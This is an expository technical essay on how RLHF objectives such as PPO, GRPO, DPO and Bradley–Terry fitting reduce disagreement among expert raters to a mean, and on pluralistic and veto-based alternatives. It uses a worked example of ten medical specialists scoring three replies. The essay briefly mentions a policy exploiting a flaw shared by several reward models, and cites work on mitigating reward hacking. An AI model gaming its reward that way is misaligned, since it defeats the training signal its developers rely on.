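# How expected-reward training discards disagreement among expert raters, and which objectives preserve it

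## Expert scores, reward models and what it means to preserve a minority judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model's behaviour using human judgments of its responses. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks in which people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write rules for one. It works best when the judges agree, but on many questions they disagree, whether they are trained specialists or members of the public. Developers must then turn conflicting judgments into one pattern of behaviour, and their choice of training objective determines what happens to the minority judgment.

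*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement among raters as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Fitting a reward model estimates the raters' standard if they share one, but if they don't, it amounts to holding a vote, usually under a rule that nobody has stated.

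### From judgments to a policy

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions. For a given prompt, raters either score one or more candidate responses or pick the better of two. Comparisons are more common, but scores carry more information because they record how strongly a rater likes or dislikes a response.

Developers then fit the reward model so that it can score responses no rater has seen. If the data are scores, least-squares fitting pulls the model's output towards the raters' average score. If the data are comparisons, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. Either way, the standard reward model produces one number per response.

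The last stage changes the language model itself, and here it helps to see that model as a policy: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The model writes a response piece by piece, with a random draw at each step, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different occasions. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.2, about one in five users who send that prompt will receive it. Training shifts these probabilities so as to maximise

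E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response that the policy π produces, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the starting model. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a policy that moves too far tends to produce odd responses that the reward model overrates. Two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, optimize this objective by sampling responses, scoring them, and raising the probability of those that score above a baseline.

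A distributional reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced one family of such models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained others on every rater's label instead of the majority's, so that the model learns how much raters vary as well as what they think on average. The distributions in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can have several peaks, and they do so more often on examples where human raters disagree more. Developers can therefore record disagreement, but maximising expected reward uses only the mean of each distribution.

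### Ten specialists and three replies

Suppose ten medical specialists read three replies to a patient's question and score each from 0 to 10. Eight favour treatment X and two favour treatment Y. Reply A recommends X, reply B recommends Y, and reply C describes both treatments and explains when each applies.

| Reply | Eight in the majority | Two in the minority | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
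| A (treatment X) | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| B (treatment Y) | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| C (both, and when each applies) | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 |

The mean for A is (8 × 10 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 8.2, so expected reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The standard deviation, which measures how widely raters' scores for the same response differ, does not affect that ranking.

The minority also could not change the winner by giving more extreme scores. Even if the two specialists scored A at 0 and C at 10, the limits of the scale, A would still lead C by 8.0 to 7.6.

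Later sections also use a harder version of the case, in which reply C is unavailable and every reply must recommend one of the two treatments.

### Where the spread comes from

Suppose a distributional reward model gives reply A a distribution with four fifths of its probability near 10 and one fifth near 1. Disagreement among experts could have produced that shape, but so could one inconsistent expert or a reward model with too little data.

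*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually clear case of expert disagreement. After a joint calibration session, three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health prompts on eight factors, using five-point scales. On one factor, how clearly a reply marked its own limits, the strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient gave a 4. Interviews showed that they differed because the strictest reserved high marks for replies that expressly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not to a professional, while the most lenient was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

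Jafari and colleagues object that the average of such scores matches no expert's judgment. Training discards even more of the disagreement, because a rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 lowers all the averages by about the same amount, leaving the order of the replies unchanged. This psychiatrist's strict standard can affect the policy only through the 28 replies they scored differently. Three raters are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but their scores show that disagreements can persist despite a calibration session and a detailed rubric.

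Scores can also vary because one expert rates the same case differently the second time. In *Can we trust naked eye assessments of the capillary refill test*, clinicians watched films of a test in which an examiner presses a child's skin and the observer judges how fast the colour returns. Three films appeared twice, without the observers' knowledge. The 15 doctors gave the same estimate in seconds both times in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the film. Requiring identical answers is a strict standard, but this is still a lot of inconsistency.

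Asking people to score the same item twice shows how much of the difference between raters comes from this kind of inconsistency. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's second scores for an image correlated with their first at 0.788 on average, while different people's scores correlated at 0.673. Some, but not all, of the difference between raters therefore reflects individuals' inconsistency with themselves.

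Few datasets allow this check. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades in which 186 physicians judged whether chatbot replies met set medical criteria. Stable differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance and the choice of criterion for 15.8 percent. Neither explained the remaining 81.8 percent. Two equally strict physicians can still pass different replies, so the 2.4 percent does not prove that physicians share a standard. Such differences fall in the remainder, along with each physician's own inconsistency, and the data cannot separate the two because each physician graded a given case only once.

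Finally, the spread may come from the reward model rather than from disagreement among people. A reward model learns from a limited sample of text and has to extrapolate to the rest, which creates what *RewardUQ* (2026) and other work call epistemic uncertainty. Developers often estimate it by training an ensemble, several reward models for the same task, and checking where their scores diverge. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ten reward models, of which eight give a suspect response a high score and two a low one. The scores split just as they do for reply A, but here no person has objected. The concern is that the policy has found a flaw that eight of the models share. Marking the response down is then a precaution against error, and more data should shrink the spread, whereas scores for reply A from a thousand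 more specialists in the same profession would still split about eight to two.

A method can measure both kinds of spread and still conflate them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes one standard deviation across an ensemble and another across human annotators, then uses both to adjust an action's score for lack of confidence. This makes sense if the annotators are all imperfectly measuring a single quantity, as the method assumes, but the ten specialists are not measuring a single quantity.

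Pooling comparisons also hides whether raters disagree with each other or a single rater is inconsistent. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or momentary lapse. If the ten specialists each compare A with B once, A wins 80 percent of the comparisons, the same share as when one wavering specialist picks A eight times out of ten. To tell these cases apart, developers need to know who gave each judgment, and they need some raters to judge the same pair twice.

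### Error, valid alternative or warning

Even if the spread comes from experts who disagree, the two low scores for reply A may be mistaken, reflect a valid alternative, or point to something the majority has missed.

In radiology, a minority reading can be a warning or an error. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked alone first, and the panels then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. A lone positive reading for a fracture was usually a warning, since the others generally accepted a subtle break once one reader had pointed it out. With lung nodules, most of the images that a majority had called clear were still called clear after discussion, which suggests that the lone reader had erred. The two panels reached opposite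 conclusions about one suspected pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. Agreement after discussion doesn't prove that a reading was correct, because the study had no independent record of what was in the patients' chests, and some readers may have given way to persuasion.

An air leak is either there or not, so at most one of those two panels was right. Choices between treatments can be less clear-cut. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* points out that colleagues with the same background, working in the same centre, may recommend different treatments for the same patient, and that polling them does not identify the right treatment.

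Even a factual question can have two good answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which dates to 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants marked responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses and was assigned to three participants. On 79 percent of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

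That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses. Raters who accepted responses independently at that rate, with no viewpoint, would produce a similar overlap on about 80 percent of prompts. The reasons that participants wrote down are better evidence of distinct and valid points of view. Chua and colleagues are still right, as a matter of logic, that a single score cannot show whether a losing answer is valid.

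Asking raters further questions can help. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explain their labels and later re-check them, and a label that its annotator no longer endorses is a good candidate for an error. But explanations are imperfect evidence too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to imitate each of nine experts who had scored business proposals. When they added an expert's own written criteria to the material, the model's accuracy fell for seven of the nine. Perhaps the experts could not put their full standard into words. They also gave their criteria in a questionnaire after scoring, so some may be rationalisations.

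Expert disagreement is often resolved by a fixed rule, without any inquiry into the disagreement itself. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to classify 792 suspicious skin lesions. In the 72 cases where fewer than five agreed, the most experienced pathologist's diagnosis became the label. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and 37 of the 72 lesions received that label, so an AI system trained on these cases learns one person's threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma.

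Averaging is therefore reasonable if the two specialists have simply made a mistake. The other eight should outvote them, and an objective that preserves minority scores will preserve the mistake as well. Averaging is harder to defend if treatment Y is a valid alternative, because some patients would do better with it. It is worse still if the two specialists have noticed that X is dangerous, because then no patient should receive reply A, however many specialists like it.

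### Four senses of "preserved"

How to preserve the minority's judgment depends on which of these situations holds. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism for language models, and each corresponds to a way of preserving a view. Voting theory provides a fourth way.

A model can also preserve the minority's answer by giving it a share of the responses. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as a chosen population is. If that population is the ten specialists, each answering with their favourite reply, the model sends reply A to 80 percent of patients and reply B to 20 percent. *VITAL* (2025), a health-care benchmark, scores this by the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the expected one. However, each patient still sees only one view,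 chosen at random. Someone also has to choose the population, and specialists at another hospital might split six to four.

Alternatively, one response can report both views, as reply C does. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. *VITAL* measures it as the percentage of the relevant values that a response covers. This approach risks false balance. If the case for Y rests on an error, reply C makes that case look stronger than it is.

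Or the policy may give the minority's answer when the context calls for it, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. Say that Y suits patients with kidney disease. If the prompt mentions the disease and most of the specialists agree that it matters, their scores will favour B, and the policy will learn to prefer B through ordinary expected-reward training. The difficulty arises when the prompt omits the deciding fact. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' ratings. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant. A policy given each student's income could serve both groups.

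In the remaining sense, a policy preserves a minority judgment by avoiding what the minority strongly rejects. The proportional veto core, an idea from the 1980s, makes this precise. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) extends it to texts that a language model generates. Larger groups can block options more easily. A group that makes up a fraction s of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − s of everything on offer.

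For two specialists out of ten, the threshold is 80 percent. If the three replies count equally, B and C together account for only 67 percent, so the minority cannot block A. The majority, whose threshold is 20 percent, can block C because its members prefer A, which accounts for 33 percent. It can also block B, so only A survives. The result changes if each reply is weighted by how often a model writes it. Suppose the model writes A 10 percent of the time, B 10 percent and C 80 percent. B and C now account for 90 percent, so the minority can block A. The majority can still block B, but it cannot block C because A accounts for only 10 percent, so only C survives. The strength of a minority's veto therefore depends on the list of alternatives, which is why Chooi and colleagues insist that the voters must find the source of that list acceptable.

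The veto rule in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also requires the members of a blocking group to disapprove of the option. If a score of 7 counts as approval, the majority can no longer block C merely because it likes A better. The two specialists still cannot block A when the three replies count equally.

These aims can conflict. A policy that splits 80 to 20 between A and B gives the minority its share of the answers, but it sends A to four patients in five, which doesn't protect those patients if the two specialists have spotted a danger. A policy that always gives reply C reports both views and avoids A, but no patient receives a plain recommendation of Y. Without reply C, the only way to avoid A is to send every patient B, which eight of the ten specialists score at 2.

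## How training on expected reward reduces a distribution to its mean

Expected-reward training on the ten specialists' scores produces a policy that favours reply A. It would produce the same policy if all ten had scored A at 8.2. This follows algebraically and holds however much a reward model records about the raters.

### The derivation

Let R be the score that a randomly chosen rater gives to response y on prompt x. For reply A, R equals 10 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Write p(R | x, y) for this distribution. With the random score R in place of a fixed score, the training objective becomes

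E over y ∼ π [ E over R ∼ p(R | x, y) [ R ] ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The inner expectation averages over raters for one response, and the outer one averages over the responses that the policy produces. For any given response the inner average is a single number, its mean score. Call it m(x, y). The objective is then

Σ π(y | x) · m(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the sum runs over all responses. The KL penalty compares two policies and contains no scores, so the raters' judgments enter only through m. Two reward models that agree on every mean define the same objective and have the same best policy, even if they disagree about everything else.

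Averaging over replies and then over raters gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order. Suppose the policy sends replies A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Each specialist in the majority gives the policy an average score of 10a + 2b + 7c, and each specialist in the minority gives it a + 10b + 7c. Weighting these scores by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 8.2a + 3.6b + 7c, the same as averaging the raters' scores for each reply first.

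Expected reward is the same whether scores are averaged first over raters or first over the policy's responses, because averaging is linear. It is therefore both a response-level objective, which first turns the raters' scores for each response into one number, and a policy-level objective, which first averages each rater's or group's score over the policy's responses. The order matters when a non-linear step, such as taking the lower of two groups' scores, comes between the two averages.

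The minority's scores still count, because each specialist contributes a tenth of every mean. If the two dissenters raised their scores for A from 1 to 10, its mean would rise from 8.2 to 10. But training discards who gave which score and how far apart the scores were. Ten scores of 8.2 would give A the same mean, as would nine scores of 9 and one of 1, so nobody could tell from the finished policy which of these panels had produced it.

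### One PPO update

The algebra describes the target that PPO approaches by trial and error. A single update shows where the distribution becomes one number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat the prompt as a situation and the whole response as one action. The same simplification works here, although in practice PPO operates on tokens, the short pieces of text that make up a response.

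Suppose the policy currently sends each of the three replies a third of the time, and leave the KL penalty aside.

1. The policy produces a batch of replies, roughly equal numbers of A, B and C.
2. The reward model scores them. A distributional model outputs A's whole distribution, but the next step needs a single number, so the training code takes the mean, 8.2. The distribution disappears here. A standard reward model outputs 8.2 directly, because it lost the distribution earlier, when developers fitted it.
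3. PPO subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the policy's current average score, which is 6.27. The result is the advantage: +1.93 for A, +0.73 for C and −2.67 for B.
4. PPO raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits.

Those limits come from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who introduced the method. Let ρ be a reply's new probability divided by its probability when the policy produced the batch. PPO maximises the average of

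min( ρ · advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage )

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, raising A's probability from 0.33 to 0.40 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no additional gain. PPO then draws a new batch and ρ starts again from 1. The limit matters in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, Schulman and colleagues obtained 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

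Clipping is one way PPO departs from the exact argument. The clipped and unclipped objectives have the same slope at the start of each round, when ρ is 1, and diverge as the policy moves. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an easily computed approximation to a limit on how far one update can move the policy. Clipping affects the path of training, but it cannot restore the spread among raters, because the advantage is reduced to a single number before PPO clips.

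The compromise reply C has a positive advantage in this first round, so its probability rises. Once the policy's average score passes 7.0, C's advantage becomes negative and PPO starts to lower its probability. Stopping early can therefore leave C with a higher probability than full training would.

### The best policy with and without a penalty

Without a penalty, the objective for the three replies is 8.2a + 3.6b + 7c, where a, b and c are the probabilities of sending A, B and C and add up to 1. Moving one percentage point of probability to A adds 0.012 to the expected reward if it comes from C and 0.046 if it comes from B. Nothing offsets these gains, so the best policy sends A every time.

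Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that without a penalty, the best policy always gives a response with the highest reward, a result they call almost trivial. If any majority of raters, even 51 percent, prefers one response to another and the reward model captures this exactly, the policy gives the preferred response every time.

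The outcome also depends on averaging the scores before optimising, which gives a single policy that always sends A. If developers instead trained a separate policy for each of the ten specialists, eight policies would always send A and two would always send B. Picking one of the ten at random for each patient would then give an 80/20 split.

The KL penalty softens this result. To find the best policy, divide the objective by β and define

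π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(m(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective divided by β then equals −KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is at most zero, and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probabilities are the starting model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the mean score.

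If the starting model sends the three replies equally often, the shares depend on β as follows.

| β | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.99% | less than 0.001% | effectively 0 |

At β = 10, the policy sends B, the minority's preferred reply, to a quarter of patients because it stays close to the starting model, which sent B a third of the time. This share does not depend on two specialists having given B a 10. It would still be 25 percent if all ten specialists had scored B at 3.6 and nobody had favoured it.

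This formula describes the optimal policy, assuming that the language model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the optimum. In practice, neither assumption usually holds. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the optimal policy stays the same.

### When the data are comparisons

Suppose the specialists compare A with B instead of scoring them, and A wins 80 percent of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a reward difference of log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. If the starting model gives the two replies equal probabilities, the best policy has odds of exp(log 4 / β) = 4^(1/β) in favour of A. At β = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, the same as the raters' split. At β = 0.1 they are 4^10 = 1,048,576 to 1, so about one patient in a million receives B.

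Smaller majorities grow in the same way:

| Comparisons won by A | Policy's share for A, β = 1 | Policy's share for A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

The reward here still reflects the disagreement, because a closer split produces a smaller difference in reward. A low β then magnifies that difference so much that the closeness of the split hardly matters. A later section covers experiments on how far this happens in real models.

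The match at β = 1 holds only if the starting model has no preference between the replies. If that model writes B nine times as often as A, the odds for A fall from 4:1 to 4:9, and A's share drops to 31 percent even though 80 percent of comparisons favour it. Xiao and colleagues found that such imbalances were common when they sampled pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the model gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a longer response's probability is the product of more terms and so tends to be lower. A minority answer can therefore survive or vanish because of the starting model's probabilities rather than the raters' preferences.

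Scores and comparisons can give different results for the same people. The specialists' mean scores for A and B differ by 4.6, which at β = 1 gives odds of about 99 to 1, while their comparisons give odds of 4 to 1. Neither figure is wrong, but the first depends on the units of a ten-point scale chosen for convenience. With more than two responses, the Bradley–Terry model also combines raters' comparisons in a way similar to the Borda count, a voting rule, as the next section explains.

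Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem as PPO, even though it trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Liu and colleagues show that its formula comes from rearranging the expression for π* above and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model. If both assumptions hold and training succeeds, DPO reaches the same policy as the two-stage method.

### Scoring each reply with a randomly drawn rater

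Sampling the specialists' scores instead of averaging them appears to preserve their disagreement. Each time the policy produces reply A, the training code could draw one specialist at random and use that person's score, so that A earns 10 four times out of five and 1 the rest of the time. The minority's low score would then appear in the training signal without being averaged with the others.

Scoring each response with one randomly drawn rater produces the same average update as scoring it with the mean of all the raters' scores. Policy-gradient methods change the policy in proportion to the score multiplied by ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes response y more likely. That direction depends on the response but not on the rater, so the average update for a given response is the direction multiplied by the mean score.

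*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. If reward noise averages to zero and is independent of what the policy does, it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It can increase the gradient's variance, by at most an amount proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of samples. Disagreement between raters does not quite fit the theorem's conditions, since the specialists disagree a great deal about A and not at all about C. But the result for the expected gradient only requires that deviations from each response's mean average to zero, which they do by definition.

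Asking ten specialists about one reply costs ten times as much as asking one, and divides the variance of the reply's score by ten. Under the same theorem, a developer with a fixed budget gets the same bound on rater noise from ten opinions on one reply as from one opinion on each of ten replies, but the second option also samples more of the policy's behaviour. Noise can also help training. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards that otherwise take only a few values, without changing their expected value, and reports faster training and better results.

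PPO's clipping can make training on individual scores differ from training on their mean. Suppose A's probability has already risen by 30 percent in the current round, past PPO's limit of 20 percent. A high score from the majority then has no further effect. A low score from the minority gives A a negative advantage, which PPO does not clip in this situation, so the score pushes A's probability back down. With the mean score of 8.2, A's advantage would be positive and there would be no such push. This difference arises only outside the limits, and each new round starts inside them, where the average update is the same as with the mean. With small steps, the minority's low scores slow the move towards A without changing where the policy ends up.

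Drawing some raters more often than others changes which policy training converges to. If half the draws came from the two minority specialists, the means would become 5.5 for A, 6.0 for B and 7.0 for C, and the best policy would send C. Developers who know who their raters are can use this deliberately. But it is still expected-reward training, with different weights that someone has to justify.

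### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every response in the group is divided by the same number, so this step doesn't specifically mark down responses that raters disagree about.

This standard deviation measures differences between responses. A group with one copy each of A, B and C, scored by their means of 8.2, 3.6 and 7.0, has an average of 6.27 and a standard deviation of 1.95. The advantages are therefore +0.99, −1.37 and +0.38. The specialists' disagreement over A, which has a standard deviation of 3.6, does not enter the calculation, so ten scores of 8.2 for A would give the same advantages.

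Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective in other ways. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies that GRPO converges to without clipping. For very large groups, the division has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation. GRPO's penalty also differs from the usual KL penalty, so the exponential formula for π* no longer gives the exact shares.

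Their result for questions with two possible answers applies to the harder version of the specialists' case, which has no reply C. If each answer has a fixed score and the groups are large, the higher-scoring answer receives a share of at least 1 / (1 + β²). With β = 0.04, the default in a widely used software library at the time, that share is at least 99.8 percent. The size of the lead cancels out of the formula, so this minimum would apply to A whether it led B by 4.6 points or by 0.01.

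Combining GRPO with randomly drawn raters makes the formula depend on disagreement, but this does not help the minority. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which response scored higher. If the eight majority specialists in the example gave A an 8 instead of a 10, A's mean would fall to 6.6, below C's 7.0, and expected-reward training would choose C. But a randomly drawn specialist would still score A above C 80 percent of the time, so GRPO with groups of two would favour A. It would count each specialist's preference equally, however strong, so the minority's strong dislike of A would no longer count for more than the majority's mild preference.

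In large groups, every response's advantage is divided by the same number, so the order of the mean scores again decides which responses gain. Using random raters increases that number. For a policy that sends the three replies equally often, it rises from 1.95 to about 3.4, which makes the effective penalty roughly three quarters stronger. The policy then stays closer to the starting model on prompts that divide the raters. This may be sensible caution, but it keeps whatever the starting model already tended to say. Vojnovic and Yun also show that removing the division restores the expected-reward objective up to a constant factor.

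### Learning the distribution, then averaging it

An early attempt to build rater disagreement into RLHF shows how the distribution can survive one stage of training and disappear at the next. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to predict what share of a population would put a response in each of six categories. The categories combine three levels of helpfulness with a judgment of harmless or harmful, and each has a fixed reward:

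| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not helpful | −1 | −3 |

PPO trains the policy on the sum of the categories' rewards, each multiplied by its predicted share. Suppose half of a population finds a response helpful and harmless, and the other half finds it unhelpful and harmful. Its reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1. A response that everyone considers harmless but unhelpful also receives −1, so PPO treats the two identically.

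Some of the detail can be lost even before this step, when the reward model is trained. The training loss measures how much probability has to move between categories to turn the predicted distribution into the true one, weighting each move by the difference in reward. "Not helpful and harmless" and "helpful and harmful" both have a reward of −1, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the loss, and the model is not penalised for confusing a useless response with a dangerous one.

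The method nevertheless did well in the tests. Human judges chose the best of five models' answers to unfamiliar prompts. They picked the version of Llama-2-7B trained with this reward model 29.7 percent of the time, the version trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model 17.0 percent, and the model without PPO training 13.6 percent. Li and colleagues generated the training data by asking a commercial language model to estimate how people would divide and to play various personas, rather than by polling a real crowd. The policy received only averages, so the improvement most likely came from richer labels producing better averages. Li and colleagues did not test whether any minority's view survived.

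Later reward models separate the mean from the variance more cleanly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives its model a separate output for each, and trains it on the proportion of annotators who prefer each response rather than on a single winner. An expected-reward objective would use only the mean.

Distributional reinforcement learning models randomness from the environment and the agent's own actions, rather than differences between people. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued for learning the whole distribution of an agent's return, the total reward it goes on to collect, instead of only its expected value. The standard form of the method still chooses actions by the mean. In the formal statement in *Anticipatory Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best action is the one whose return distribution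 has the highest expectation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that predicting a full distribution also gives a neural network more to learn from than predicting one number, which improves its performance even when the goal is still the highest expected return. The first such algorithm, C51, did much better on many Atari games than one that predicted only expected values. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that theory did not yet explain these results, and that it was unclear whether the benefit extended to simpler tasks. Bellemare and his co-authors note that earlier researchers had used return distributions to make agents sensitive to risk. That requires a rule for choosing actions other than maximizing expected return, and a distributional reward model needs the same change before its extra detail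 can affect the policy.

### The case for the mean

Maximising the mean has a respectable utilitarian defence. Utilitarians judge a choice by the total benefit to everyone affected, and if the specialists' scores measure benefit, maximising the mean maximises that total. Always sending A earns 82 points across the ten specialists, compared with 72.8 for an 80/20 mixture of A and B and 70 for always sending C. Preferring the mixture or C therefore means sacrificing some of the total to distribute it better among the specialists.

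Averaging can also protect a minority that a majority vote would overrule. In the changed example, where the majority scores A at 8, C has the highest mean even though eight of the ten specialists still prefer A. C wins because the two dissenters object strongly to A, while the others would lose little with C. A majority vote would select A because it doesn't count how strong each preference is.

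This defence holds only if a point on one specialist's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. A specialist who uses the whole range from 1 to 10 has more influence on the ranking than one who scores everything between 6 and 8, and the difference in range may reflect only habit. The scores also come from specialists, while the benefits and harms fall on patients.

The statistical defence of averaging is stronger when the raters are all trying to measure the same thing. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the standard result that the average of m annotators' labels is an unbiased estimate whose variance falls as 1/m. If the specialists' scores for A were independent measurements of one true value, each with an error of 3.6 points, the average of ten would have an error of about 1.1. Halpern and colleagues note that methods that treat disagreement as noise around a common truth have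 worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

Averaging removes only errors that differ between raters. *On Training in Imagination* proves that a systematic bias in the rewards stays in the gradient no matter how many samples the policy generates. If all ten specialists trained at a hospital that overrates treatment X, their mean score for it will be too high. In that case, the two dissenters may be the only raters whose scores correct for the bias.

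Expected reward is also convenient because one score from one unidentified rater is enough for an unbiased update. An objective with a non-linear step generally needs more data, such as several scores for the same response or a record of which group each rater belongs to. Liu and colleagues argue that the first decision is what to estimate: an average, the view of a subgroup, a personal preference or some more robust combination. Developers who don't collect raters' identities have already largely made this decision.

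The mean is also the same whether the losing specialists vary from one question to the next or are always the same two, though the consequences differ. If each of the ten specialists is in the minority on a different fifth of the prompts, maximising the mean serves them all well overall, and the higher total justifies their occasional defeats. If the same two lose every time, because they belong to a school of medicine that the other eight reject, all the harm falls on their patients and no later prompt makes up for it.

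## What the preference data and the reward model must retain

The alternatives to expected reward require data on how the scores for each reply are spread, who gave them, or both. Developers often have neither, because they mostly collect comparisons rather than scores and, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, typically don't record which rater made each one. Pooled comparisons may not even be enough to estimate the mean score.

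### The voting rule inside Bradley–Terry fitting

A reply's Borda count is its average share of wins against a reply drawn at random from the pool that raters compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model, fitted to pooled comparisons, ranks replies by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that is free to give each reply any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

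1. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, and σ for the Bradley–Terry function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. At the best fit, the slope of the training loss with respect to each reply's reward r(y) is zero.
2. Apart from a positive factor, that slope is the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z). Setting it to zero makes y's average predicted win rate equal its average observed win rate, which is its Borda count.
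3. The average of σ(t − r(z)) over z rises with t, and it is the same function of t for every reply. A higher Borda count therefore always goes with a higher reward.

If the ten specialists compare every pair, A beats B, A beats C and C beats B, each 80 percent of the time. The average win rates are 80 percent for A, 50 for C and 20 for B. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.97 for A, 0 for C and −0.97 for B, which imply that A beats B 87 percent of the time and C 73 percent. Both predictions are wrong, and the fit preserves only their average of 80 percent.

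Here the means give the same order as the reward model, but this isn't always the case. When the majority scores A at 8, as in the earlier variant, C has the higher mean, so training on scores would favour C. No specialist's ranking changes, so the comparisons are the same and a reward model trained on them still puts A first.

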